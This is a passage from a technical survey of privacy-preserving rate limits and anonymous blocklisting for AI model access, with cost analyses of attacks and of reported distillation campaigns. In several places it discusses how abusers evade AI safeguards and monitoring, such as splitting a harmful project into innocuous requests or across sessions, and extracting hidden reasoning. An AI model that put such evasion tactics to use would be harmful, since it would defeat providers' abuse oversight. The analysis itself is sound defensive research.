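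Van Bulck and colleagues noted that because nobody could link an SGX attestation to its signer, a key extracted from one compromised machine could undermine trust in every machine. They put the number of affected devices in the millions and thought it unlikely that an owner would find signs of the attack in the computer's usual logs.

Tags make some thefts visible, because owners have a reason to investigate when the provider refuses their request as a repeat. This does not help owners who rarely use the service or who blame the refusal on a software fault.

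Tags also loosely limit how many requests a thief with a leaked issuer key can make unnoticed. In the earlier example of a million users with 100 requests a day each, more than 100 million tags in a day would prove that somebody was forging credentials. But if honest users send only 20 requests each, a forger could send up to 80 million a day without exceeding that total.

### When extraction costs more than it gains

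Extracting a key may be possible but cost more than the key is worth. In a scheme with tags, the endorsement key of an unenrolled chip gives a thief one more allowance. Akama and colleagues put the price of a TPM at about $20, so a thief who only wanted to exceed the cap would do better to buy a chip if extracting a key cost more than that. Computing one 2,048-bit key through ROCA would have cost at least a thousand times the price of a chip.

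This defence is weaker against attacks that are easy to repeat. Once somebody has written the software for an attack like TPM-Fail's, using it on another vulnerable computer takes little extra work. The defence also fails when one key can represent many devices, or when a TEE keeps the count. For example, a free service might use a design like CACTI and accept attestations from servers. If an average request cost the provider one cent, a user who spent $1,000 to extract a key would recover the money after 100,000 requests. A program sending one request a second would reach that number in about 28 hours.

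The cost of an attack protects privacy even less. If a provider with a million STAR users spent $1,000 to extract its TEE's keys, it would pay a tenth of a cent for each user's history. The main deterrents would be the law, the provider's reputation and the risk of an employee revealing the scheme. According to Chuang and colleagues, earlier work put the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, and projects that relied on TEEs often argued that physical attacks needed an expensive laboratory. That argument no longer holds after the 2025 attacks.

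### A chip that works against its owner

A chip can also fail by enforcing the cap but revealing its owner. A manufacturer might choose a chip's secret before selling the chip and keep a copy. It could then recognise all of that chip's signatures, even though nobody else could link them. A chip could also encode its identity in the random-looking parts of a signature. The owner cannot easily check for either, because a TPM is designed not to reveal its secrets.

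The 2017 DAA design by Camenisch and colleagues, described earlier, protects against both, because the chip and its host each hold part of the secret and choose the signature's random number together. In the toy group of powers of 2 modulo 23, Monday's basename hashed to 4. Suppose the chip holds 3 and the host holds 5, so the full secret is 8. The chip computes 4³ = 18 and the host computes 4⁵ = 12. Their product modulo 23 is the pseudonym, 9, which equals 4⁸. A manufacturer that secretly knows the chip's 3 can compute 18, but it cannot recognise 9 as the pseudonym without the host's 5.

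The provider can then rely on the chip, because the host cannot sign without it, while the user can rely on the host, whose software the user may be able to inspect or replace. If one company supplies both the chip and a closed operating system, the user loses most of this protection, because that company could subvert both.

Privacy can also fail without any malice from the manufacturer. *SGX Remote Attestation Is Not Sufficient* (Swami, 2017) reported largely negative results about the anonymity that Intel claimed for EPID in SGX. Another group then found a weakness in Intel's EPID code. Firmware Security's *CacheQuote* reports that a malicious attestation provider could use this weakness to break the unlinkability of EPID signatures. The attestation provider checks those signatures, so it is one of the main parties EPID was supposed to hide the signer from. The flaw was in the processor's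 software rather than in EPID's mathematics, and users had no protection against it.

### Who has the right hardware

A quota that depends on specific hardware excludes people without it. Of Scrappy's three versions, only the one for TPMs worked without changes to existing software or standards. No security token on sale could make DAA signatures. Akama and colleagues later wrote that CACTI has a fundamental limitation because it excludes computers without a TEE. Only the sixth to tenth generations of Intel's processors for personal computers included SGX.

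Cloud servers are a particular problem for AI quotas because many programs that call models run on rented virtual machines. A virtual machine may have a virtual TPM, which is software that behaves like the chip. A virtual TPM has no manufacturer's proof that it is unique, so Scrappy cannot accept it unless something ties it to real hardware. The cloud company could vouch for its customers instead, but a customer can create a new virtual machine in minutes. The cap would therefore have to apply to the customer's cloud account, the kind of account that the credential was supposed to replace.

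STAR avoids much of this exclusion because the user needs only ordinary software. But it must also stop people from registering twice, and one method it suggests is a certificate from a security chip, which would exclude the same people.

Hardware requirements also give manufacturers and issuers power over who can use a service. Scrappy's issuer keeps a list of approved manufacturers. The Trusted Computing Group's list of TPM makers had 26 entries in 2023, and Akama and colleagues expect issuers to support only a handful of device types, because each type takes work to maintain. A user could enrol a single chip with several issuers and get an allowance from each, so Akama and colleagues suggest that strict services accept credentials from only one issuer, which would then decide alone which devices qualify.

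Akama and colleagues also suggest that, for sensitive actions, services could require an expensive device, such as a processor that costs several hundred dollars and has a built-in TPM. This would make it harder for an attacker to acquire hundreds of devices, but it would also exclude honest people who cannot afford one.

Manufacturers can also withdraw support. When Intel closed its EPID attestation service, any quota that relied on it would have needed a replacement, even if its cryptography still worked.

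To avoid excluding people without a suitable device, Scrappy lets them fall back on whatever the service offered before, such as a CAPTCHA or a code sent to their phone, though they may have to give up some privacy. This fallback weakens the cap because attackers can use it too. If solving puzzles or renting phone numbers is cheaper than acquiring chips, the strength of the hardware makes little difference.

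## Blocking abusers and spotting patterns without identities

A cap limits how fast someone can misuse a model but does not stop them. A user who spends all of Monday's 100 requests trying to get past a model's safeguards gets another 100 on Tuesday. A provider with user accounts would normally do more than rely on the daily limit.

### What accounts allow

Suppose somebody sends a model 60 versions of a forbidden request over a week, and the model refuses every one. If the requests all come from one account, the provider can notice the pattern. It can then read the customer's earlier requests to see whether the model answered any that it should have refused, close the account, and name the customer if a court orders it to.

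If the requests are unlinkable, the provider can't tell that the 60 it refused came from one person. It therefore can't see the pattern or look up the sender's other requests, and it has no name to give the court. It may still be able to block the sender, because cryptographers have found several ways to block a user nobody can identify.

The April 2026 IETF draft on Anonymous Bot Authentication, which uses ARC to limit automated visitors to websites, states that abuse controls that rely on knowing the abuser's identity, such as deny lists and audits of a bot's behaviour, do not work with anonymous authentication. Rate limits still work, and so do conditions that apply to a whole class of bots. A site can also refuse everyone approved by a particular attester, but that shuts out the attester's honest customers too.

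The draft leaves attesters to judge individual bots, since a site cannot build up a reputation for a visitor it never recognises. But an attester does not see what its customers do at the site. An AI company that relied on an outside attester would have evidence of misuse but not the user's name, which only the attester would know.

### Leaked keys and listed signatures

With Direct Anonymous Attestation, verifiers can refuse chips whose secrets have leaked. The check takes one exponentiation for each leaked secret and adds no work for honest users. But abusers have no reason to publish their own secrets, so this method catches only stolen keys.

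Intel's variant, EPID, can also block a chip whose secret nobody else knows. As Camenisch and colleagues describe it, the provider takes the pair B and K = Bᶠ (where f is the chip's secret) from an abusive request's signature and adds it to a public list. To sign anything after that, every chip must prove that its secret did not produce any pair on the list, and the provider never learns which chip it has blocked.

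The toy group of powers of 2 modulo 23 shows one way to prove this. Suppose the chip with secret 3 sends an abusive request signed with B = 13 and K = 13³ = 12, and the provider lists the pair. The chip with secret 7 now wants to sign:

1. It computes 13⁷ = 9 and divides the listed K by this, which gives 12 / 9 = 9.
2. It raises the result to a random power, say 2, and sends the answer, 9² = 12.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that it calculated this with the secret in its credential.
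4. The verifier accepts because the answer is not 1. The random power hides the 9 from step 1.

The blocked chip would get 12 / 12 = 1 in the first step, and every power of 1 is 1.

Each listed signature needs its own proof, so the server's work on each request grows in proportion to the list's length. *PEREA*, which introduces a later blocking scheme, identifies this as the bottleneck.

### Nymble: fast blocking with two trusted parties

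Websites such as Wikipedia used to block all Tor users because they could not tell a vandal from the rest. In *Nymble*, Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues offered a quick way to block only the vandal, provided users trust two organisations not to collude.

1. Once a day, the user connects directly to a Pseudonym Manager, which sees the user's IP address and returns a pseudonym derived from it.
2. The user shows the pseudonym to a Nymble Manager through Tor, and receives a series of tickets for one website. There might be one ticket for every five minutes of the day, or 288 in all.
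3. The user shows the website the current ticket. Without further information, the website cannot link it to the user's other tickets.
4. If the user misbehaves, the website sends the ticket to the Nymble Manager. In return it gets a seed, a value that lets it recognise that user's later tickets until the day ends.

The user's earlier visits remain unlinkable. The user's software also checks the blocklist before it connects, so a blocked person can avoid presenting tickets that the website would recognise.

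Checking a user takes the website about a millisecond. Tsang and colleagues estimate that an older method would have taken tens of seconds with 1,000 people on the blocklist. But the Pseudonym Manager has the user's address and the Nymble Manager has the website the user wants, so their combined records would show who visits which website. Either manager could also frame an honest user or let a blocked one back in. If an AI company ran both, its users would have to trust that it kept the records apart.

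### Blocklists without a trusted party

BLAC (Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials) doesn't need the two managers. In this scheme, from Tsang (2010) and three co-authors, each user sends a ticket made from a hidden secret, much as in EPID. The provider lists the tickets from abusive requests, and every user proves that none of the listed tickets is theirs.

In tests on a dual-core desktop computer, BLAC's server took 0.06 seconds to check a user against an empty list. With 400 entries it took 0.46 seconds, and the user's computer took another 0.73 seconds to make the proof. At that rate of about a millisecond of server time per entry, a list of 10,000 would have kept the server busy for ten seconds on every request, and the user would have had to send 2.7 MB each time. Modern processors are faster, but the work still grows in proportion to the list. A provider could reduce it by asking for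 the proof once per session instead of once per request.

One abuser can add hundreds of entries to the list by running many sessions at once before anyone reacts. Tsang and co-authors therefore recommend combining BLAC with a periodic cap, such as the one Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues proposed in 2006. If each user may connect ten times a day, nobody can add more than ten entries a day. A blocklist makes up for what a cap cannot do, but it also needs a cap to stay short.

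With a small change, several services can share one blocklist, so an abuser blocked by one AI company could not just move to another. But sharing leaks information. If Wikipedia used only YouTube's list and refused an anonymous visitor, it would learn that the visitor had been on YouTube.

In PEREA, the server's work does not depend on the length of the list, and users prove only that their last n tickets are not on it. Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *zk-promises* that n must be small because the user's work grows with it. The provider therefore has to spot an abusive request before its sender makes n more, after which the proof no longer covers that request's ticket. That might suit a forum where people post a few times a day, but an AI agent could make n more requests within minutes.

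*SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) reduced the server's work so that it grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The user's software divides the list into chunks, then makes and stores a proof for each. It later combines these into a single short proof, disguised afresh each time so that the server cannot recognise it. For a list of four million entries, this proof is about 130 kB, whereas BLAC's would be more than 500 MB. The main drawback is that new users have to process the whole list before they can send anything.

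Lifting a mistaken ban can also take a lot of computation. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *ShadowBlock* that when SNARKBlock's operator removes one entry from the list, all the remaining users have to redo their proofs. This took each user 0.54 seconds in their tests with a list of 1,024 entries. With ALPACA, another recent scheme, other users had nothing to redo, but the person whose ban had ended needed 7.4 to 17.5 seconds of computation to regain access. Deng and colleagues report 0.30 to 0.35 seconds for their own scheme, whether the operator adds or removes entries.

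### zk-promises: penalties that arrive later

Shih and colleagues instead have the user's device store the record that a provider would normally keep in an account.

1. The record contains, for example, a reputation score and a rate limit. A public bulletin board stores only a commitment to it, so nobody else can read it.
2. With each request, the user proves that the record allows it and gives the provider a random ticket.
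3. If the provider later decides that the request was abusive, it posts the ticket on the board with an instruction, such as "ban" or "subtract 3 points".
4. The user's software looks up all its open tickets and applies any instructions it finds. Zero-knowledge proofs prevent it from skipping one.
5. To send another request, the user must prove that the software has done this recently, for instance within the past 24 hours.

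The user's work depends mainly on how many tickets they have open, rather than on how many people the provider has banned. On an eight-core desktop computer, with a board that could hold about 67 million tickets, proving good standing took 347 milliseconds and looking up one open ticket took at most 585 milliseconds. The average active editor of the English Wikipedia makes about eight edits a day, so they would need roughly five seconds of computing. An AI agent making 1,000 requests a day would need nearly ten minutes, although processing tickets in batches would shorten this.

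| Scheme | User's time | Server's time | What makes it slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nymble | No proof to make | About 1 ms | Very little, but users must trust two managers |
| BLAC | 0.73 s with 400 entries | 0.46 s with 400 entries | Every entry on the list |
| SNARKBlock | 0.54 s with 1,024 entries | Under 30 ms with 16.8 million entries | The list, but only slightly for the server |
| zk-promises | 0.35 s, plus up to 0.59 s for each open ticket | 2.8 ms | The user's own recent requests |

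BLAC was timed on a much older computer than SNARKBlock and zk-promises were, so the table exaggerates how slow it is compared with them.

A ban in zk-promises can take almost 24 hours to take effect if the abuser's software checked the board just before the provider posted the ban. Requiring more frequent checks would shorten the delay but create more work for honest users.

The rate limit can also depend on the user's reputation. In Shih and colleagues' example, someone with a score above 10 can make ten edits a day, while everyone else can make only one. An AI provider could similarly lower the cap for a user who kept sending suspicious requests, without knowing who they were.

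### ACT: keeping the change

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) let a server block a user without a blocklist, by withholding the new credential that would hold the user's remaining balance. Schlesinger, in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, gives this as one of three reasons to prefer ACT to ARC or Privacy Pass tokens. Blocking a thousand people this way does not slow down the checks on everyone else.

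The server can also charge more for suspicious requests. Suppose each request requires a deposit of 20 credits, and the server refunds 19 if the request looks ordinary and none if it looks suspicious. A user who starts with 100 credits can make 81 ordinary requests but only five suspicious ones. A false alarm leaves an honest user with 19 fewer requests, a much milder penalty than a ban.

ARC has no such mechanism, so Cloudflare considered two ways to add one. In the simpler design, the user sends a Privacy Pass token with each ARC request and receives a new one unless the server decides to block them. Cloudflare's main criticism is that the server must judge the user from one request, although an attack may become apparent only over many. Users must also wait for one request to finish before starting the next, and a block at one website applies at all of them.

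The other design pairs ARC with ACT. The user may present the ARC credential only once at each website, in exchange for an ACT balance there. Each suspicious request then uses up more of the balance, so evidence from several requests can add up. A blocked user cannot get a second balance because the ARC credential no longer works at that site. Cloudflare describes this as a rudimentary defence, and the website still cannot compare two requests from the same person.

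With ACT, the server also has to check a request for abuse before it returns the change. If a reviewer discovers abuse the next morning, the user already has a new credential that nobody can connect to the request. The server could hold back the change until a slower check finishes, but honest users would have to wait too. The tickets in zk-promises avoid this problem but require much more work from the user.

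### A deposit the provider can destroy

Crapis and Buterin's proposal for anonymous API credits uses a financial penalty. Besides the deposit that pays for requests, the user puts a policy stake, S, into the smart contract. If a request breaks the provider's rules, for instance by asking how to build a weapon, the provider sends the request's tag to the contract and may include evidence. The contract then destroys S.

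The provider cannot keep the money, so it has no direct financial reason to accuse honest users. Every penalty appears on the blockchain, where outsiders can count the penalties and examine any evidence. But they cannot tell from the count how many penalties were unjustified, and the evidence may be only a hash, which nobody can judge without the original prompt.

The tag is designed not to reveal which deposit it came from, and Crapis and Buterin do not explain how the contract finds the right S to destroy.

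They also don't describe an appeal process. A wrongly accused user could in principle prove in zero knowledge that the tag was theirs without revealing which deposit they made. But to show that the request was harmless, they would have to publish it, and the text might identify them. Even a successful appeal would not bring the money back, because the contract has destroyed it. The stake would have to be large to deter determined abusers, but a large stake would require users to trust the provider's classifiers a great deal.

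### Patterns that no single request reveals

OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs and safety identifiers can reveal misuse spread over several requests, but both would lose most of their value if the requests were unlinkable.

Scores can recover part of what is lost. The person who sent 60 forbidden requests would lose ACT credits or reputation points with each one, and would run out long before the sixtieth. This works because each request is suspicious enough to be penalized. It fails against someone who splits a harmful project into 40 ordinary-looking questions, because none of them would be penalized. If an account linked the questions, an investigator who became suspicious of one could read the other 39.

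In principle, zk-promises could support more complex rules, because the user's record can hold several scores and any program can be run on them. A provider might keep hidden counts of requests on different subjects and require proof that a user had not combined them in a dangerous way. But the provider would have to write the rule before the misuse happened, whereas an investigator with account logs can look for something new after an incident. The user's software also has to read each penalty to apply it, so an abuser would find out which requests had looked suspicious, while a provider with ordinary accounts can watch one without its owner noticing.

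Anonymity doesn't affect checks on individual requests, because a classifier needs only the text. The model can also refuse an anonymous user just as it would a customer with an account.

A provider can also still check for abuse within a session. It can read a whole conversation, or everything an agent does during one task, and end the session if an abusive purpose becomes clear. An abuser can avoid this by splitting the work between sessions, but context doesn't carry over from one to the next. The abuser must then either explain the background again each time, which gives the provider more chances to notice the abuse, or combine the results without the model's help.

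The provider can still count requests of each kind across all its users. Suppose requests about a newly discovered software flaw rise from 200 a day to 2,000. The provider can see the increase and tighten its safeguards for everyone, but it cannot tell whether one organised group or 1,800 curious programmers caused it, let alone block only the group. It also cannot use these counts to detect small-scale abuse, such as that of one abuser capped at 100 requests a day among 20 million other requests.

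A provider could also try to group anonymous requests by writing style and subject, with the errors described earlier. But more accurate grouping would leave honest users with less anonymity.

### Should anyone be able to open an identity?

Some systems let an outside body, such as a court, identify a sender in exceptional cases. Each request includes the sender's name, encrypted so that only that body can decrypt it, and a zero-knowledge proof that the name matches the credential.

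Several bodies can share the key so that none of them can use it alone. For example, a straight line can hide the key, as in the rate-limiting nullifiers described earlier, with each body holding one point on the line. Any two bodies can then recover the key together. With a parabola instead of a line, recovering the key takes three bodies.

The best argument for this arrangement is that blocking an abuser prevents further use but does nothing to find someone who has already used a model's answer to hurt people. Without a way to reveal identities, a provider that receives a court order can hand over only the text, the time and whatever network records it has. A participant in the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal argued that know-your-customer and anti-money-laundering rules would stop OpenAI from adopting such a system at all.

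*BLAC*, by contrast, says that letting a third party remove someone's privacy at any time is too strong a punishment for misbehaviour. In the Nymble paper, Tsang and colleagues add that if a complaint can expose users' past activity, they have to worry about whether the judge will be fair. Blocking carries less risk, because a person blocked by mistake loses access but stays anonymous. Users also cannot check whether the key holders have secretly identified anyone. If the key leaked, whoever had it could identify the user behind every request the provider had stored. A whistleblower might reasonably avoid such a service, especially if a court of the government they were writing about held the key.

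Making the feature optional would not fully solve this. If the provider can see who has declined, those users form a smaller anonymity set and may attract suspicion.

With zk-promises, investigators may also get evidence from the user's device, which must store its open tickets. Anyone who seizes the device or subpoenas its contents can link the owner to those requests. If tickets expire after 24 hours, this exposes only the last day's requests. It helps investigators who already have a suspect, but it cannot lead them from a harmful request to the person who sent it. Shih and colleagues warn that even this exposure may make such systems unsuitable for extremely sensitive uses.

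Opening identities also does not help a provider detect misuse, because someone must find the harmful request before a court can ask who sent it. For ordinary chat, the benefit seems too small to justify storing an encrypted name with every question about an illness or an employer. The case for storing names is stronger for the few capabilities that companies already offer only to people who show an identity document, since those users would otherwise have no anonymity.

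## How many caps one attacker can hold, and which misuse a cap slows

Blocking an abuser achieves little if the same person can enrol again for a few cents. If each credential is capped at K requests per window, an attacker with N credentials can make K × N. Under Akama and colleagues' definition of security for STAR, an attacker who has registered N times wins only by getting more than K × N requests accepted in one window.

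### The price of one more enrolment

Suppose one more enrolment costs c dollars and lasts for L windows before it expires or the provider blocks it. If the attacker uses the whole allowance, enrolment adds

c / (K × L)

to the cost of each request. Take a cap of 100 requests a day and an enrolment that lasts 30 days. At $0.26, about the price of a phone verification in the United States, enrolment adds less than a hundredth of a cent per request. At $20, it adds two thirds of a cent.

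A provider can raise the attacker's cost by making enrolment more expensive, lowering the cap or shortening the life of each credential. Halving the cap has the same effect on the attacker's cost as doubling the price of enrolment, but an honest user pays for enrolment once and is limited by a low cap every day.

### What enrolment can rest on

The best-documented price is for phone verification. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes vendors who use thousands of SIM cards to receive verification texts for people who want fake accounts. Over the year to July 2025, the average price per verification was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US. The researchers attribute higher prices in Australia ($3.24) and Japan ($4.93) to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Vendors can sell each verification cheaply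 because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms.

These prices come from *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), which tracks more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. A verification for an AI service may cost more or less than the average. Some purchases also fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If each attempt costs $0.26 and 21% succeed, each successful verification costs about $1.24 on average, unless the vendor gives refunds.

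Other checks have similar gaps. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, argue that phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware login keys are too easy to collect to show that two users are different people. Virtual cards can get around payment-card checks. AI-generated images and avatars increasingly pass selfie and video-call checks, and criminals can buy photographs of people holding up their passports. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists a seller of TikTok accounts that have already passed China's real-name check, and another offering high-trust Google advertising accounts for £5 to €300.

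A refundable deposit excludes poor users more effectively than rich attackers. An attacker who deposits $100 gets it back later and loses only the interest, about $0.42 a month at 5% a year. A student who cannot spare $100 cannot enrol. Deposits deter attackers much more if the provider can destroy them, as in Crapis and Buterin's proposal.

Free credit can even make enrolment profitable. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) describes a reseller called Poison Claude that hoarded $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud service and had nearly 900 active users. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security. In one month, Okta also recorded more than 105,000 attempts from 251 internet addresses to sign up for an AI video company's free trials.

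| Enrolment rests on | Price of one more | Who is shut out | Who learns the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | $0.08 to $4.93 on average, depending on the country | People without their own number | The attester learns the number, which may lead to a name |
| Payment card | Low if virtual or stolen cards work | People without a card | The bank, and whoever takes the payment |
| Security chip | About $20 | People without a suitable chip, and programs on rented cloud machines | The issuer learns which chip enrolled, but needs no name |
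| Refundable deposit | Interest, about $0.42 a month on $100 | People who cannot spare the money | Perhaps nobody, although a payment record may lead to a name |
| Identity document | Unknown for AI services, but verified accounts for other services are on sale | About 850 million people with no official document | The attester |
| Personhood credential | Unknown, and dependent on the issuer's check | People who cannot pass that check | The credential's issuer may, but the AI provider does not |

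### One credential per person

A personhood credential shows only that its holder is a real person. In Adler and colleagues' design, an issuer, such as a government or a charity, gives each person at most one. If people enrol with identity documents, the issuer can keep a list of the document numbers without recording which credential went to whom. It can then refuse a second application from the same person but cannot trace what anyone does with a credential.

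When the holder visits a website, the site receives a zero-knowledge proof and a pseudonym that stays the same for that person at that site. This suits a forum that wants one account per person, but it does not by itself provide an unlinkable quota, because an AI provider could use the pseudonym to link all the hospital pharmacist's requests. To avoid this, the pharmacist would have to show the personhood credential once, at enrolment, and then use a scheme such as ACT for the requests. Adler and colleagues also describe a version in which a service counts how often someone has used a credential for one purpose without learning which credential it is.

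Who can take part depends on what the issuer checks. Requiring identity documents excludes people who have none, including many refugees. Almost everyone could provide a fingerprint or iris scan, but many privacy groups object to these, and outsiders cannot easily confirm that a scanner has no hidden functions. In a web of trust, existing members vouch for new ones, so a newcomer needs neither a document nor a scan, but one person may collect several credentials by having separate circles of friends vouch for them.

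Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist, so that no single body controls who counts as a person online. If an AI provider accepts five issuers, one person can hold five credentials and make 500 requests a day under a cap of 100 per credential. The provider could lower the cap to 20, but then someone with only one credential would get only 20 requests a day. Even so, a limit of five credentials per person is far stricter than a phone check that an attacker can pass thousands of times.

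### Borrowed allowances

An attacker who can enrol only once may rent other people's allowances. In the earlier example, a million users each have a cap of 100 requests a day but send only 20, which leaves 80 million unused. An attacker who wanted 3 million requests a day could get them from the spare allowances of 37,500 users, and every request would be within somebody's cap.

Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the personhood check and then hand their accounts to bots. Workers already solve CAPTCHAs for bots at a fraction of a cent each. A strict cap reduces how much usage each person can sell, but not how many people are willing to hand over their accounts.

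Researchers have proposed several deterrents:

- Credentials can expire quickly, or the issuer can check regularly that the original holder still has them. A buyer then has to keep paying the seller to renew.
- The original holder can have an easy way to cancel and replace a credential, so a buyer can never be sure of keeping it. But if replacement is too easy, people may collect extra credentials that way.
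- A credential can be tied to something its owner would not share. Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya proposed in 2001 that lending one credential should mean lending all of them, or revealing a valuable secret such as the key to a bank account.

Expiry and cancellation work best against theft and outright sale. Tying a credential to a valuable secret discourages copying, but a lender can share access without copying anything. The lender's own computer can accept a stranger's prompts, attach valid proofs and send back the answers, even if the credential is locked inside a security chip.

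Resale is already common with named accounts. Kirk found access to AI models on sale at 70% to 90% below the usual subscription price. Some of this access came from stolen login tokens and API keys. One victim received a bill for $25,000, and an organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes part of the demand to researchers and students who cannot afford official prices or live in places where the companies do not sell access. Checking that each account belongs to one person would not remove either reason for buying.

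Buyers of resold access risk reaching a different model from the one advertised. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that resold GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The first round of tests flagged differences in behaviour from the official models at seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the ten others. For identical requests, five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input text tokens than the official API. Anonymous tokens could make resale more attractive by removing the risk of reaching the wrong model. A blind-signed token works for anyone who has it, so a buyer could use it directly with the AI company.

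### The distillation campaigns

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can use the same method to copy a model without permission. Distillation takes many requests, so it is a good test of what a cap could do.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The overall average is about 670 exchanges per account, but Moonshot's "hundreds" of accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 each.

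Anthropic did not publish how long these campaigns lasted, so the average does not give a daily rate. A cap of 100 exchanges a day would have slowed an average account only if it did all its work in less than a week.

Later figures are more useful. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a letter to US senators that describes nearly 29 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts between April and June, or about 1,150 per account. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. It also gave dates and the number of accounts for parts of several campaigns.

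| Company and activity | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | One day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, cleaning up captured reasoning | 273 | 770,609 | Ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, replaying its users' conversations | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | Ten days | About 6 |

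These numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. TechInformed reported in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* that none of the three companies named in February had yet responded publicly. A September 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI supports the general accusation and names Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad).

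OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar effort, first seen in July 2026, to extract the hidden reasoning its models produce before answering. OpenAI linked part of this effort to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence. The number of accounts and requests matters more for a cap than who was behind them.

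### Which daily caps would have mattered

Anthropic's lowest standard API tier allows 4,000 requests a minute. Under that limit alone, a single account could have sent Alibaba's 3 million requests in a day, at about 2,100 a minute, although limits on spending and text tokens would have stopped it much sooner. To slow distillation, a request cap would have to be far lower than the ones API customers have now.

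It would also affect ordinary users. AI companies do not publish how many requests each user sends, so the next table assumes that a million people send an average of 20 requests a day, and that the share who want more than K requests a day falls off as e^(−K/20). For each cap, the table gives the largest share of each campaign that could have continued with the same number of accounts.

| Daily cap | Ordinary users who would hit it | Alibaba's peak | Zhipu | Xiaomi | Moonshot |
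|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 779,000 | 0.6% | 2% | 38% | 90% |
| 10 | 607,000 | 1% | 4% | 75% | 100% |
| 100 | 6,700 | 12% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | Fewer than one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A cap of 100 would have cut Alibaba's peak by at least 88% and Zhipu's activity by at least 65%. The estimate that it would affect fewer than 1% of ordinary users is too low, because coding agents can send hundreds of requests a day.

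No reasonable cap would have limited Moonshot's accounts, because each sent fewer requests than many people send in one conversation. Moonshot was passing on questions from its own customers, who thought they were using a Moonshot model.

The table also assumes that the attackers would not have opened more accounts. To keep up 3 million exchanges a day under a cap of 100, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts, about 26,500 more than it used. At $0.26 each, the extra phone verifications would have cost about $6,900. Zhipu would have needed about 500 more accounts, which would have cost about $130. If each account had required a $20 chip, the extra cost would have been about $530,000 for Alibaba and $10,000 for Zhipu. Even $530,000 might not deter a large technology company, though buying and running tens of thousands of chips would be harder to hide than buying text messages.

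Attackers have already managed accounts on this scale. In February, Anthropic described a network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies also spread their requests over several AI providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. Each provider's cap would therefore limit only part of a campaign.

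Reducing the volume may not be enough either. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring large improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. An attacker with 50 credentials, each allowing 100 requests a day, could collect the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February in 30 days.

A distiller can also use other people's conversations instead of making requests itself. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought records of users' conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect the conversations of the reseller's customers. Those customers could each have stayed within a personal cap.

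Changes to the models may slow distillation more than caps do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

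Defences that work on the model's output can also protect a service with anonymous users. But Anthropic places extra restrictions on new API accounts, and an anonymous version of that measure would need a credential that proves how long ago its holder enrolled.

### Misuse that needs many requests

Fraud can need almost as much volume as distillation. Anthropic's September report describes a company that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. They sent at least 25,000 real users about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or about 169,000 a day. With a daily cap of 100, the company would have needed nearly 1,700 credentials. Phone verifications for that many credentials would have cost about $440, and chips about $34,000. With a separate credential for each invented person, the company would have averaged only 36 messages a day per credential, well within the cap.

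How much a cap slows spam depends more on what the provider counts. Adler and colleagues mention a 2017 US public consultation that received nearly 18 million comments from bots. To generate that many with a model in 30 days, one per request, a spammer would need 6,000 credentials, each capped at 100 requests a day. With 50 comments per request, they would need only 120. A cap on text tokens would close this gap, because 50 comments are about 50 times as long as one.

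Caps do more against spam and fraud than against distillation, because spammers and fraudsters often earn little from each message. A charge of two thirds of a cent could make a spam campaign unprofitable, whereas an AI company that wants to copy a leading model can afford much more.

### Misuse that needs few

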